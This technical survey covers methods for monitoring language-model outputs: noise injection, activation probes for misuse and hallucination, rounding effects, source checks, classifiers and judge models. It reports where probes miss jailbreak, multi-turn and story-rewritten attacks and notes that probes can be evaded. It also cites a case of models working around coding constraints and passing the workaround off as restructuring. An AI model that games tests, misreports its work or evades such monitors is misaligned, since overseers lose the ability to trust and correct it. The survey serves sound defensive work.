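ĥ = h + ε

The noise ε is added in the MLP blocks, the parts of a transformer that process each token separately. This is roughly the same as changing some of the model's weights. Each run uses a new ε, which stays the same for every chosen layer and every token in that run.

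In a first test, Liu and colleagues ran Llama-2-7B-chat ten times on each of the 1,319 GSM8K problems, using greedy decoding and noise with α = 0.07. The final answers varied more on problems where the most common answer was wrong. This variation correlated at 0.58 with the variation from sampling at a temperature of 0.5. Noise and sampling therefore capture partly different uncertainty, and combining them may work better than using either alone.

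The main experiment used six models of 2 to 13 billion parameters. It compared ten samples at a temperature of 0.5 with ten that also had added noise.

| Question set | AUROC with sampling only | AUROC with sampling and noise | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.51 to 0.77 | 0.57 to 0.83 | 0.046 |
| CSQA (common sense, multiple choice) | 0.59 to 0.77 | 0.62 to 0.80 | 0.020 |
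| TriviaQA (short factual answers) | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.011 |

Liu and colleagues suggest that mathematics benefits most because the effect of the noise accumulates over many reasoning steps. For short factual answers, the gain is small enough that an operator might prefer a simpler method.

These figures show what noise adds to sampling. They don't directly measure how well noise would check a greedy answer, because the study counted a question as a hallucination when the most common answer among the ten runs was wrong. An operator who serves the answer from the model without noise should compare the noisy runs with that answer and measure the AUROC again.

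The size of the noise, α, needs tuning. If α is too small, nothing changes, and if it is too large, the model makes mistakes it would not otherwise make. Liu and colleagues used validation data to choose α separately for each model and question set, and the best values ranged from 0.01 to 0.11. When they instead set one noise level for Llama-3.2-3B, relative to the size of its activations, the AUROC on GSM8K was 0.799, compared with 0.827 with separate tuning and 0.765 without noise. The single setting therefore kept a little over half of the gain.

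Using the same noise in every layer also helped. Each layer of a transformer adds its result to a running total, so independent noise in different layers partly cancels out. Independent noise reached 0.802 on the same model and problems.

Noise injection requires access to the activations, which customers of hosted models don't have. Liu and colleagues found that the noise itself added no noticeable delay, and runs with different noise can share a batch, but the model must still generate an answer for each run. If the operator records the noise seed and uses a batch-invariant engine, repeating the check will give the same result.

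### Dropout and gradients

Dropout, an older way of disturbing a model, sets a random share of the activations to zero. Many current language models were trained without it and can be sensitive to losing activations. Liu and colleagues found that dropping 1% of the activations in the upper MLP layers reduced accuracy on CSQA from 70.1% to 67.5%, whereas accuracy with added noise was 70.8%. If the disturbance itself causes errors, disagreement between runs is less informative about the original answer.

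*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) connects changes to the input with changes to the weights. It argues that a small change to the input embeddings, the numbers that represent the input tokens, has locally the same effect as some small change to the weights. The idea is easy to check for a single layer that multiplies an input x by weights W. If the input changes by δ, the result is

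W(x + δ) = Wx + Wδ

For a given input x, adding Wδxᵀ / (xᵀx) to the weights W has the same effect as adding δ to x. The paper's detector therefore changes the embeddings and looks for confident wrong answers using gradients, which measure how strongly the model responds to small changes. It performed about as well as dropout at a 30% rate. The paper presents this as proof of the equivalence, but it is weaker evidence than that, because two detectors can have the same AUROC and flag different answers.

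Changing the text and changing the activations had different effects in Liu and colleagues' tests. For Llama-3.2-3B, shuffling the worked examples in the prompt changed the AUROC by between −0.004 and +0.014 across the three question sets, while adding noise to the activations raised it by 0.011 to 0.062. Using both gave the highest AUROC on all three sets, but by at most 0.007 over noise alone.

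### One question through all three checks

Suppose a user asks a model "What is the capital of Turkey?" and sees its greedy answer, "Istanbul". The operator runs the model five more times with each method and flags the answer if at least two of those five runs disagree with it. The outputs in this table are invented.

| Check | Invented outputs | D |
|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, sampled at T = 0.5 | Istanbul, Ankara, Istanbul, Istanbul, Ankara | 0.4 |
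| Five rewordings, greedy | Istanbul, Istanbul, Istanbul, Ankara, Istanbul | 0.2 |
| Same prompt, greedy, five noise vectors | Ankara, Istanbul, Ankara, Ankara, Istanbul | 0.6 |

Sampling and noise both flag the answer. The two disagreements under sampling show that the model gives Ankara a substantial probability, and those under noise show that small changes inside the model are enough to put Ankara first. Rewording misses the error. Only "In which city does Turkey have its seat of government?" produced a disagreement, because the other four versions kept the word "capital", which this invented model associates with Istanbul.

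The operator could run all three checks and flag the answer if any check flags it. That would catch more errors, but if each check flags 5% of correct answers and their false alarms are independent, the combination flags 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of them. It would also take 15 extra runs.

All three checks still miss confident errors, which *Towards Unification of Hallucination Detection and Fact Verification for Large Language Models* (2025) traces to falsehoods in the training data. If a second model learned from many texts that call Istanbul the capital and gives "Istanbul" a probability of 0.999, all 15 runs will probably return it and the answer will pass. Checking the answer against an atlas would expose the error.

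## Reading the model's internal activations with probes

An operator who has the model's weights can also look for evidence in the activations from the run that produced the answer. At each layer, the activations for each token are a list of numbers, often several thousand long. An activation probe is a small classifier trained to detect something from these numbers, such as a request for help with a cyberattack or an answer that is probably false.

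A probe works even if every run gives the same output. The model computes its activations before it picks a token, so a probe can read them whether the model samples or decodes greedily. Repeating a request gives the same probe score, but scores still differ between requests, so the monitor can rank bad cases above good ones.

### Building a linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds the results. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, the score and the probability are

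z = w · h + b

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The operator builds and runs the probe in five steps:

1. Choose a layer and one or more token positions, such as the last token of the prompt.
2. Collect examples of both kinds and label them, with y = 1 for harmful and y = 0 for harmless. Run the model once on each and store the activations.
3. Find the w and b that minimise the average of −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]. The model's own weights do not change.
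4. Set a threshold using labelled examples that played no part in the fitting.
5. In deployment, compute z from the activations of each live request and raise an alarm if it passes the threshold.

Suppose a layer has only three activations, with w = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and b = −0.5. A prompt with h = (2, −1, 0.5) scores 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 1.2, which gives a probability of 0.77. A prompt with h = (0.5, 1, 1) scores −0.1, which gives a probability of 0.48. A probability threshold of 0.6 would flag only the first prompt.

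Running the probe adds almost no computation because the model computes the activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that uses all 46 layers of a model with 4,096 activations per layer. The probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

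### Combining scores over a long text

A probe scores the activations at each token, and these scores have to be combined into one score for the whole prompt. The simplest way is to average them, but a short harmful passage barely changes the average of a long prompt. If ten tokens score 5 and the other 9,990 score −2, the average is −1.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt.

Taking the highest score instead solves this problem but causes more false alarms on long texts, which have more chances to produce a high score by accident. If one in 100,000 ten-token passages exceeds the threshold by chance, a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, and one of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance.

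In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both problems. They trained probes on short prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash, then tested them on prompts of close to a million tokens, mostly program code. Some probes used an exponential moving average, a running score that gives half the weight to the newest token and half to everything before it. Others used attention, here a weighted average whose weights the probe learns.

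| How the probe combines tokens | False alarms on long harmless prompts | Long attacks missed |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% |
| Attention-weighted average of all tokens | 0.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest exponential moving average | 13.6% | 1.7% |
| Highest single-token scores, after training with attention | 44.0% | 0.0% |
| Highest attention-weighted average over ten tokens | 1.2% | 3.0% |

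Of the methods in the table, only the one in the last row kept both error rates low, and Kramár and colleagues selected it for their further tests. The ordinary attention probe also worked when trained on long prompts, with 1.2% false alarms and 1.3% of attacks missed, but this training was 22 times as expensive.

### Semantic entropy probes

Semantic entropy only works if the sampled answers can differ. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) proposed doing the sampling once, offline, instead of during deployment. The operator uses the sampled answers to train a probe that predicts semantic entropy from the model's activations in a single run.

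For each training question, the model writes a greedy answer, and the operator stores the activations at one token. The model then writes ten more answers at a temperature of 1, and the operator computes their semantic entropy. The operator labels each question's entropy "high" or "low", choosing the cut-off that keeps the values in each group as close as possible to the group's average. With entropies of 0, 0, 0.5, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.0, for example, the cut-off falls between 0.5 and 1.5. The operator then trains the probe to predict the label from the stored activations.

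Kossen and colleagues tried probes at two token positions, one near the end of the answer and one at the last token of the question, where the probe can estimate the uncertainty before the model has written anything. The labels come from the model's own samples, so nobody has to check which answers are correct. In their tests on four question sets, these probes transferred better to new kinds of question than probes trained on correctness, but they did not perform as well as the sampling methods, which take about ten times as much compute.

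A later comparison, *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), gave less consistent results. It tested 16 methods for detecting false answers on 17 datasets, with GPT-4o-mini judging which answers were correct. The table gives the average AUROC on its question-answering datasets. Perplexity is a score based on the average log-probability of the answer's tokens.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
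|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.810 | 0.658 | 0.648 | 0.729 |
| Semantic entropy from five samples | 0.625 | 0.660 | 0.590 | 0.587 |
| Probe trained on correctness (SAPLMA) | 0.810 | 0.760 | 0.809 | 0.740 |
| Perplexity | 0.760 | 0.712 | 0.666 | 0.672 |

The semantic entropy probe was among the best methods on Llama-3.1-8B but did worse than perplexity on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. Its results also varied by task. On Llama-3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.878 for calls to software tools and 0.648 for summaries.

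On three of the four models, the probe surprisingly beat the quantity it was trained to predict. Five samples give only a rough estimate of the spread, and a probe fitted to many questions may average out some of that noise. It may also have picked up signs of error unrelated to the spread.

*OpenHalDet* split each dataset into training and test parts, which favours probes trained on correctness, so its results don't contradict the finding that semantic entropy probes transfer better. An operator who has labelled answers from their own traffic should probably train probes on correctness. Without labels, they can start with semantic entropy.

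The labels used to train a semantic entropy probe also don't distinguish consistent wrong answers from consistent right ones. If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the label is "low entropy", and the probe learns to treat such cases as safe. Correctness labels would mark that answer as wrong, so a probe trained on them might learn to recognise confident errors.

### Probes against misuse

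Google and Anthropic have both developed probes to detect misuse of their commercial models. Kramár and colleagues report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on Gemini to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to classify because attackers and defenders often ask nearly the same question.

They set the threshold by weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, and 25 times as heavily as a false alarm on a harmless question about security. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which received each prompt with instructions to classify it.

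| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms: ordinary coding prompts | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms: harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Missed: short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Missed: attacks spread over several turns | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Missed: attacks with published jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Missed: attacks rewritten as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 2.64% | 2.04% |

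The probe handled published jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) better than Flash, but missed twice as many attacks that another model had rewritten as stories. Flash had the lowest weighted error of any single classifier in these results, although Kramár and colleagues in places describe their probes as more accurate than the language models. Their more cautious claim, that the probes are about as accurate at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, fits these results better.

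If 100 requests in a million are attacks, the probe catches about 91 of them and raises about 7,000 false alarms. This is one reason to use a probe as the first of two stages, with a slower classifier checking what it flags.

Anthropic's work began with prompts about biological weapons. In 2025, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful (*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*). A probe that used the highest exponential moving average across tokens performed about as well as a separate classifier that needed 2% of the main model's compute. A probe that averaged all tokens did worse than the smallest classifier they tested, at 0.6%. Retraining a copy of the model's final layer did better than either probe and roughly matched a classifier at 25%. They give illustrative compute figures of about 4% for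 the retrained layer and 0.1% for the probes, because the real figures would reveal the model's design.

The 2026 system also reads the model's answer while the model is writing it, which complicates the training. If two conversations open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one later includes a request for a weapon, ordinary training pushes the probability for the shared opening towards 0.5, because the label covers the whole conversation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this by averaging the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger an alarm, and then weighting each position's error by exp(z̄), where z̄ is the averaged score. A position with z̄ = 3 counts about 400 times as much as one with z̄ = −3, so the harmless opening barely affects the fit, while a confident false alarm in a harmless conversation is penalized heavily.

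The team tested this probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to extract dangerous information. At a threshold that flagged 0.1% of a public set of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe did worse when it read fewer layers. It did almost as well as a classifier the team had trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, but the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions. The two made different mistakes, so averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

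The team ran the production version of the probe on all traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month from December 2025, without letting it block anything. The probe passed about 5.5% of exchanges to the Haiku classifier, and the combined score would have led to refusals in 0.05% of all exchanges. Some of those refusals may have been justified, so the false-alarm rate is at most 0.05%. Paid testers spent about 1,700 hours attacking the system and found one serious weakness. According to Anthropic's *Next Generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system adds about 1% to the cost of running the model, compared with 23.7% for the first version, which had no probes.

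Researchers have also trained probes to detect deception by the model and to identify high-stakes conversations. These probes are built the same way and differ only in their labels. Google's step of taking the highest average over a short window comes from the work on high-stakes conversations.

### Scores that need no labelled failures

Some failures are too rare or too new for anyone to have collected examples. An operator can then record the activations of ordinary traffic and flag requests that look unusual. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance D, which compares each deviation with the normal amount of variation:

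D² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

Here μ is the average of the ordinary activations, and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and which vary together. Suppose two unrelated activations have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. A request that differs from the average by 1 on the first and 0.5 on the second has D² = 1 + 25 = 26. The second activation contributes nearly all of this total, despite differing by less, because it normally varies so little. A layer with 4,096 activations has more than 8 million separate entries in Σ, so an operator would normally reduce the activations to a few dozen combinations first.

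Distance from the average is an imperfect sign of a bad answer. A question in a rare language may be far from the average and still get a good answer, and a common misconception may look ordinary.

Published results for simple activation statistics are discouraging. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested whether such statistics could predict how badly GPT-2, a small model from 2019, would do on each next token, beyond what its output probabilities already showed. He used a rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for perfect agreement. The correlation was −0.002 for the overall size of the activations, −0.057 for the share that were active and −0.110 for the activations' entropy. A linear probe trained on the same activations reached 0.282. He did not test the Mahalanobis distance, which uses more information than these simple statistics.

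Other methods learn from unlabelled text instead of measuring distance. *OpenHalDet* includes three that can score a single run. MIND trains on activations recorded while the model generates text. Its AUROC on question answering ranged from 0.754 to 0.784 across the four models, a narrower range than the semantic entropy probe's. HaloScope estimates which unlabelled answers are likely to be false, then trains a classifier on those estimates, and its AUROC was at most 0.609. CCS looks for a direction in the activations that separates pairs of contrasting statements, and its AUROC was at most 0.617. A fourth method, EigenScore, compares the activations of several sampled answers, so like any consistency check it fails under deterministic decoding.

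### What the probe has learned

A probe finds whatever separates the two groups of training examples, which may not be what the operator wants to detect. If all the harmful examples mention malware and the harmless ones don't, the probe can succeed by detecting the topic. Google's training data therefore included harmless questions about real security incidents. Experts chose these questions because they resemble attacks. A probe can also predict a failure well even if the activations it reads don't cause the failure, so changing those activations might not affect the answer.

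Probes for errors often detect the model's confidence, which an operator can get more easily from token probabilities. Carmichael measured how much of a probe's signal remained after he accounted for the probability of the top token and the overall size of the activations. In GPT-2, the probe's correlation with the model's loss fell from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, an average of 60% of the signal disappeared.

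The remainder varied greatly between models. It was 0.286 in Llama 3.2 1B but only 0.091 in the 3B version and 0.093 in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen 2.5 3B it was 0.263. Mistral 7B has the same number of layers and the same width as Llama 3.1 8B, but its remainder was 0.313. In the Pythia models, which share their training data and method, the signal almost disappeared in the three runs with 24 layers and 16 attention heads but remained in the six others. In one of those three, the remainder fell from 0.314 early in training to 0.106 at the end, although the model's predictions kept improving. Larger probes did not recover the lost signal.

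This is a preprint by one independent researcher, and it measures errors in predicting the next token, not false answers. But the *OpenHalDet* results fit the pattern. The probe trained on correctness beat perplexity by about 0.05 on both Llama models, the two models that Carmichael found to have little signal left. The margin was 0.14 on Qwen3-8B and 0.07 on Qwen3-14B. Before relying on a probe for errors, an operator should therefore compare it with a score from the token probabilities on the model they use.

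It is unclear how much the remaining signal helps in practice. Carmichael reports that a probe trained on Wikipedia text caught about one in eight of the confident errors that a monitor of output probabilities missed, while flagging 20% of answers. If one in eight is a share of those missed errors, flagging 20% of all answers at random would have caught more of them.

### Labels and live traffic

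The labels limit what a probe can learn. A person can usually label a prompt as misuse by reading it, but the text is not enough to label deception, because the same false sentence can be a lie or a mistake. Researchers often have to set up situations in which the model has a known reason to deceive, and a probe may then learn to recognise the set-up instead of the deception.

Live traffic also differs from the training data, and a probe can miss some kinds of attack far more often than its average error rate suggests. Google's simplest probe missed 14% of short attacks, 63% of attacks spread over several turns, and 70% of attacks that used published jailbreaks. In Carmichael's tests, a probe for Qwen 2.5 7B lost its signal completely when he trained it on general web pages instead of Wikipedia. An operator can reduce the problem by training on many kinds of traffic and testing on kinds left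 out of training.

Attackers also shift the inputs by searching for prompts that probes score low. Kramár and colleagues say their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the defence. The 2025 Anthropic probes were not tested against such attacks, because the testers had attacked a different model with different safeguards. Training can also teach a model to evade probes.

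### How rounding affects a probe

Batch size and number format also differ between a probe's training and its live use. An operator might fit a probe to activations from one set-up and then run it on a busy server, where rounding changes the activations slightly. Khatri (2026) measured the effect on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*.

The study used batch sizes of 4, 8 and 16 and three number formats. Float32 stores each number in 32 bits, while float16 and bfloat16 use 16. Bfloat16 covers a wider range of sizes than float16 but keeps fewer significant digits, so its rounding steps are eight times as coarse. Each model read film reviews, text messages and general questions and then generated 20 tokens greedily. Khatri trained 768 probes to recognise positive reviews or spam, using activations from the last prompt token and from generated tokens 5, 10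 and 20. Khatri trained each probe on one set-up and tested it on the others.

At the prompt, the probes gave nearly the same results in both runs. Their accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points, and only 0.076% of individual verdicts changed, or about one in 1,300. The prompt text was the same in both runs, so the only difference was rounding.

During generation, rounding could also change the text. The next table shows what happened when only the batch size differed between two runs.

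| Number format | Different first token | Different token at position 20 | Probe verdicts changed at the prompt | Probe verdicts changed at token 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 2.1% | 25% | 0.14% | 3.6% |
| float16 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| float32 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In float32, none of the probe's verdicts changed in 201,960 comparisons. In bfloat16, the two runs had produced different tokens by token 20 in a quarter of cases. The same rounding noise changed the model's first token 15 times as often as it changed the probe's verdict. A probe for a clear-cut property has only two outcomes, and most examples are far from its threshold, while the model's top candidates for the next token are often nearly tied.

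Khatri then separated the cases by whether the text had changed. Across all combinations of batch size and format, the probe's verdict at token 20 changed in 12.9% of cases where the two runs had produced different tokens, and in 0.15% of cases where the tokens matched at every recorded position. Changes in the verdict therefore came almost entirely from changes in the text. The probe was no less accurate on text that had diverged.

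Measuring only accuracy would have missed most of these changes. At token 20, 2.8% of verdicts changed, but accuracy moved by only 0.31 points because about as many verdicts switched in one direction as in the other. The AUROC moved by at most 0.05 points on a scale of 100. An operator can measure how stable a probe is by running the same requests under two set-ups and counting the verdicts that differ.

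One combination, Gemma-3-4B in float16, failed completely because the activations were too large for the format and became "not a number" (NaN). In most programming languages, comparing NaN with a threshold returns "false", so a monitor that raises an alarm when the score exceeds the threshold would never raise one. The software should check for NaN and stop if it finds any.

Safety probes may be more sensitive than these results suggest. Spam and film reviews are easy to classify. A misuse probe has to separate very similar requests at a low false-alarm rate, so more cases are close to its threshold. Commercial servers also run batches that are larger than 16 and less regular. The float32 runs for the two larger models used a different graphics processor from the other runs, but comparisons made on a single processor led to the same conclusions.

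### What deterministic serving changes

Deterministic serving makes little difference for a probe that reads only the prompt, since rounding changes so few verdicts. It matters more for a probe that reads the answer, because a batch-invariant engine produces the same tokens each time a request is run, so the probe gives the same verdict. An investigator can then rerun a flagged request and see the score that triggered the alarm.

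Identical runs do not make the probe more accurate. If it misses an error on the first run, it misses that error on every run, and a harmless question that triggers a false alarm triggers one again on every retry.

Float32 also gave repeatable verdicts in Khatri's tests, but it needs twice the memory of the 16-bit formats. Khatri suggests letting the model generate text normally, then feeding the finished text back through it in a fixed set-up, where the probe scores it. The text may still differ between runs, but the same text always gets the same verdict. When a cache returns a stored answer, the model doesn't run and the probe has no activations to read, so the operator either stores the probe's score with the answer or feeds the stored text back through the model in the same way when a new probe becomes available.

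## Having a second system check each output

Confidence scores, extra runs and activation probes all draw on the model that wrote the answer, so they can miss its confident errors. A second system can use information the model did not supply, such as a test result, a document or what a different model has learned. It needs only one output, so it works just as well when every run returns the same text.

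### Rules and executable tests

The simplest check is a fixed rule that takes the answer and returns pass or fail. It can confirm that the lines of an invoice add up to the total, or that a command is on a list of permitted ones. Rules take little compute and give the same result every time, but they cover only properties that someone thought of and could define exactly. A rule that checks the total, for example, would miss an invoice that adds up but charges the wrong customer.

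If the answer is code, the operator can run it on test inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The tests expose an error only if at least one input triggers it. If a program fails on 5% of inputs, 20 random tests have a 64% chance of exposing the error.

Models can also pass tests without doing the task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes coding tasks in which the models sometimes worked around a constraint they should have respected, and Astra often presented the workaround as ordinary code restructuring. In another evaluation, a model has to improve a smaller model's test score. OpenAI adds a judge model that looks for forbidden methods, such as training on the test questions, and sets the result to zero if it finds any.

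### Comparing an answer with its source

Many deployed models answer from documents or database results that other software has fetched for them. A source check takes this material, the question and the answer, and looks for claims that the material does not support. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes one such pipeline, HaluGate. In its example, a user asks when the Eiffel Tower was built, and a database returns "1887-1889" and a height of 330 metres. The model answers that the tower dates from 1950 and is 500 metres tall. HaluGate then works as follows:

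1. A small classifier reads the question and decides whether it asks for facts. Requests for poems or help with code skip the remaining steps.
2. A second model reads the source, question and answer together and labels each token of the answer as supported or unsupported. HaluGate keeps labels with a confidence of at least 0.8 and joins neighbouring tokens into passages, here "1950" and "500 meters".
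3. A third model compares each passage with the source. A contradiction gets a severity of 4 and a claim that the source doesn't settle gets 2. If the source supports the passage, HaluGate drops the flag as a false alarm.
4. The system blocks the answer, adds a warning or only logs the result, depending on the operator's settings.

The developers report a median delay of 76 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 5 seconds for a large judge model. The delay rises to about 365 milliseconds for sources of 16,000 tokens.

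Accuracy is a bigger problem than speed. The token detector in step 2 has an F1 score of 59% on unsupported text. F1 combines precision P, the share of flags that are correct, with the detection rate R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

According to the developers, about a third of the detector's flags are wrong, and it misses nearly half of the unsupported claims. Step 3 can remove wrong flags but cannot recover claims that step 2 missed, so the full pipeline still misses nearly half. The developers give no accuracy figures for the pipeline as a whole.

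When the model answers from memory, a source check has nothing to compare the answer with. HaluGate labels such answers "unverified" if the question asks for facts. The operator can search for documents to check the answer against, but the result then depends on which documents the search finds. A source check will also pass an answer that faithfully repeats a source that is wrong.

A second system can also score correct answers as more suspicious than incorrect ones. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detection methods on 600 answers from four models with at most 3 billion parameters. A judge model and a method that checked answers against retrieved text both tended to make this error. The study and its models were small, but the fault is easy to test for with a few hundred labelled answers.

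### Classifiers trained on text

An input-output classifier reads the request, the answer or both, and returns the probability of a particular problem, such as help with making a weapon. Engineers train it on labelled examples, as they do with a probe, but it reads text instead of activations. An operator can therefore use one with any hosted model.

*Exstill* (2026) summarises how Anthropic built its first Constitutional Classifiers. Anthropic generated training examples from a constitution, a document that sets out what is and isn't allowed, and trained one classifier to check inputs and another to check outputs. On 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks, the success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals on live traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points.

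Classifiers are weakest on material unlike their training examples, and they can miss harm that is spread over several requests. OpenAI warns in its system card that a user can combine individually permissible steps across sessions and accounts into something harmful. A classifier that reads one exchange at a time can't detect this. OpenAI has therefore given its monitors more context to read for users it considers high-risk.

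A slow classifier may also raise an alarm after the user has read the answer. This can happen when the classifier runs separately from the main response. According to *Exstill*, OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner, a model that reasons about whether content breaks the rules, this way to avoid delaying users.

### Judge models

A judge model is a general language model that receives the request, the output and written instructions on what to assess. Sometimes it also receives a reference answer or a second answer for comparison. It returns a verdict or score, often with reasons. The operator can change what it assesses by rewriting the instructions, without retraining it.

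Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges at temperature zero and collected about 541,000 judgments. They compared the verdicts with human or reference labels using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge picks the better of two answers 68% of the time and guessing would be right 50% of the time, κ is 0.18/0.50, or 0.36. The table shows six of the judges. The agreement figures come from JudgeBench, which has 350 pairs of answers labelled for objective correctness. Position bias is how far the share of wins for the answer shown first differs from 50%, and it was measured on a different question set, MT-Bench.

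| Judge | Agreement with labels | κ | Position bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.4% | 0.841 | 3.8 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 95.6% | 0.875 | 0.4 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.2% | 0.606 | 8.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80.4% | 0.578 | 12.5 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.6% | 0.325 | 4.7 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 64.5% | 0.289 | 19.2 points |

The best judges were good at recognising the correct answer, and the small ones were not much better than guessing. But a judge's rank on one task poorly predicted its rank on another. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth on MT-Bench, which records human preferences, and 20th on JudgeBench.

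On MT-Bench, 85% agreement corresponded to a κ of about 0.48. Chance correction alone does not explain such a large drop, because with two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70. The drop is probably this large because the agreement figure leaves out ties, while κ may include them.

Human preference labels are also easier to match than they seem. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) reproduced 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench with classifiers that used only surface features of the text. In their main test, they edited either the surface of an answer or the quality being judged. Judges scored 0.945 out of 1 for ignoring surface edits but only 0.319 for responding to edits that changed the quality being judged. An unchanged verdict can therefore mean that the judge failed to detect an important change.

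A reference answer makes the judge's task much easier, but a live monitor rarely has one. *OpenHalDet* used GPT-4o-mini, one of the weakest judges in the table, to label answers and gave it known correct answers to compare them with, so its labels are probably better than 67.6% suggests.

### Repeating a judge's verdict

Operators often run judge models at temperature zero to get reproducible verdicts. Like the model it checks, a judge that decodes deterministically gives the same output each time it sees the same input, so rerunning it adds no evidence that its verdict is correct.

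Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both had a repeat reliability above 0.95 in Norman and colleagues' tests, despite their strong position bias. A judge that always chose the answer shown first would be perfectly repeatable but useless. It is better to use a second run to swap the two answers, because this changes the input. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that even MiniMax-M2.7, one of their stronger judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts after a swap. When a verdict changes, the operator can send the case to a person.

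Hosted judges, like other hosted models, often give different results across runs at temperature zero. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) measured variation in 0.13% of verdicts for a Claude Haiku judge and 5% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, rising to about 40% on close calls. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 reduced the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Rerunning a judge can help identify close calls, but a verdict that doesn't change may still be wrong.

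Sampling the judge at a higher temperature does not remove its biases either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that each judge scored essays about as strictly at a temperature of 0.7 as at zero. Averaging more runs brings the score closer to the judge's own average, which may be too harsh or too lenient. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports a similar result for a measure of how inconsistently a judge compares two answers. For one Qwen3 model on hard cases, this measure was 0.379 at temperatures of both 0.1 and 0.9.

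Yang and colleagues calculated how little repeated votes are worth. They describe the dependence between votes by a correlation ρ, which is 0 if the votes err independently and 1 if they always err together. Their model lets the chance of a correct vote differ between cases, following a beta distribution with parameters

α = ps and β = (1 − p)s, where s = 1/ρ − 1

and p is the accuracy of one vote. The table applies this to a judge with an accuracy of 80%.

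| Correlation between votes | Accuracy of a five-vote majority |
|---|---|
| 0 | 94% |
| 0.70 | 81% |
| 0.95 | 80% |
| 1 (deterministic judge) | 80% |

The measured correlations on LLMBar, a set of deliberately difficult comparisons, were 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax judges and 0.94 to 0.97 for Qwen3 judges, all sampled at temperature 0.7. Five votes therefore cost five times as much as one and improve accuracy by at most one percentage point in this example. Panels of different judges also did worse than they would if their errors were independent.

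### Using a different model

Another model can check an answer without producing a verdict. In *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, Gorbett and Jana (2026) feed the question and one greedy answer to a second model, the verifier, and record the probability pₜ it gives to each of the answer's T tokens. Their main score is cross-model perplexity:

CMP = exp(−(1/T) · Σₜ ln pₜ)

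If the verifier gives three tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8, CMP is 1.26. If the second probability is 0.02 instead, CMP rises to 4.11. In one example from the paper, Llama-3-8B answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the verifier gives "1942" a low probability. An alternative score, cross-model entropy, averages the verifier's entropy across positions. It measures how uncertain the verifier is about each token rather than the probability it gives the chosen one.

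Both scores require the verifier's probabilities but not those of the monitored model. A customer can therefore use an open-weight verifier to compute the scores for a hosted model that does not expose its log-probabilities. The verifier processes the answer in a single pass, which takes much less compute than generating one.

The next table gives average AUROCs for pairs of open-weight models in which the verifier was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than the other model. The models had at most 8 billion parameters. MMLU is a set of multiple-choice knowledge questions.

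| Check | MMLU | TriviaQA with a source passage | TriviaQA from memory | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier's probability that the answer is true | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
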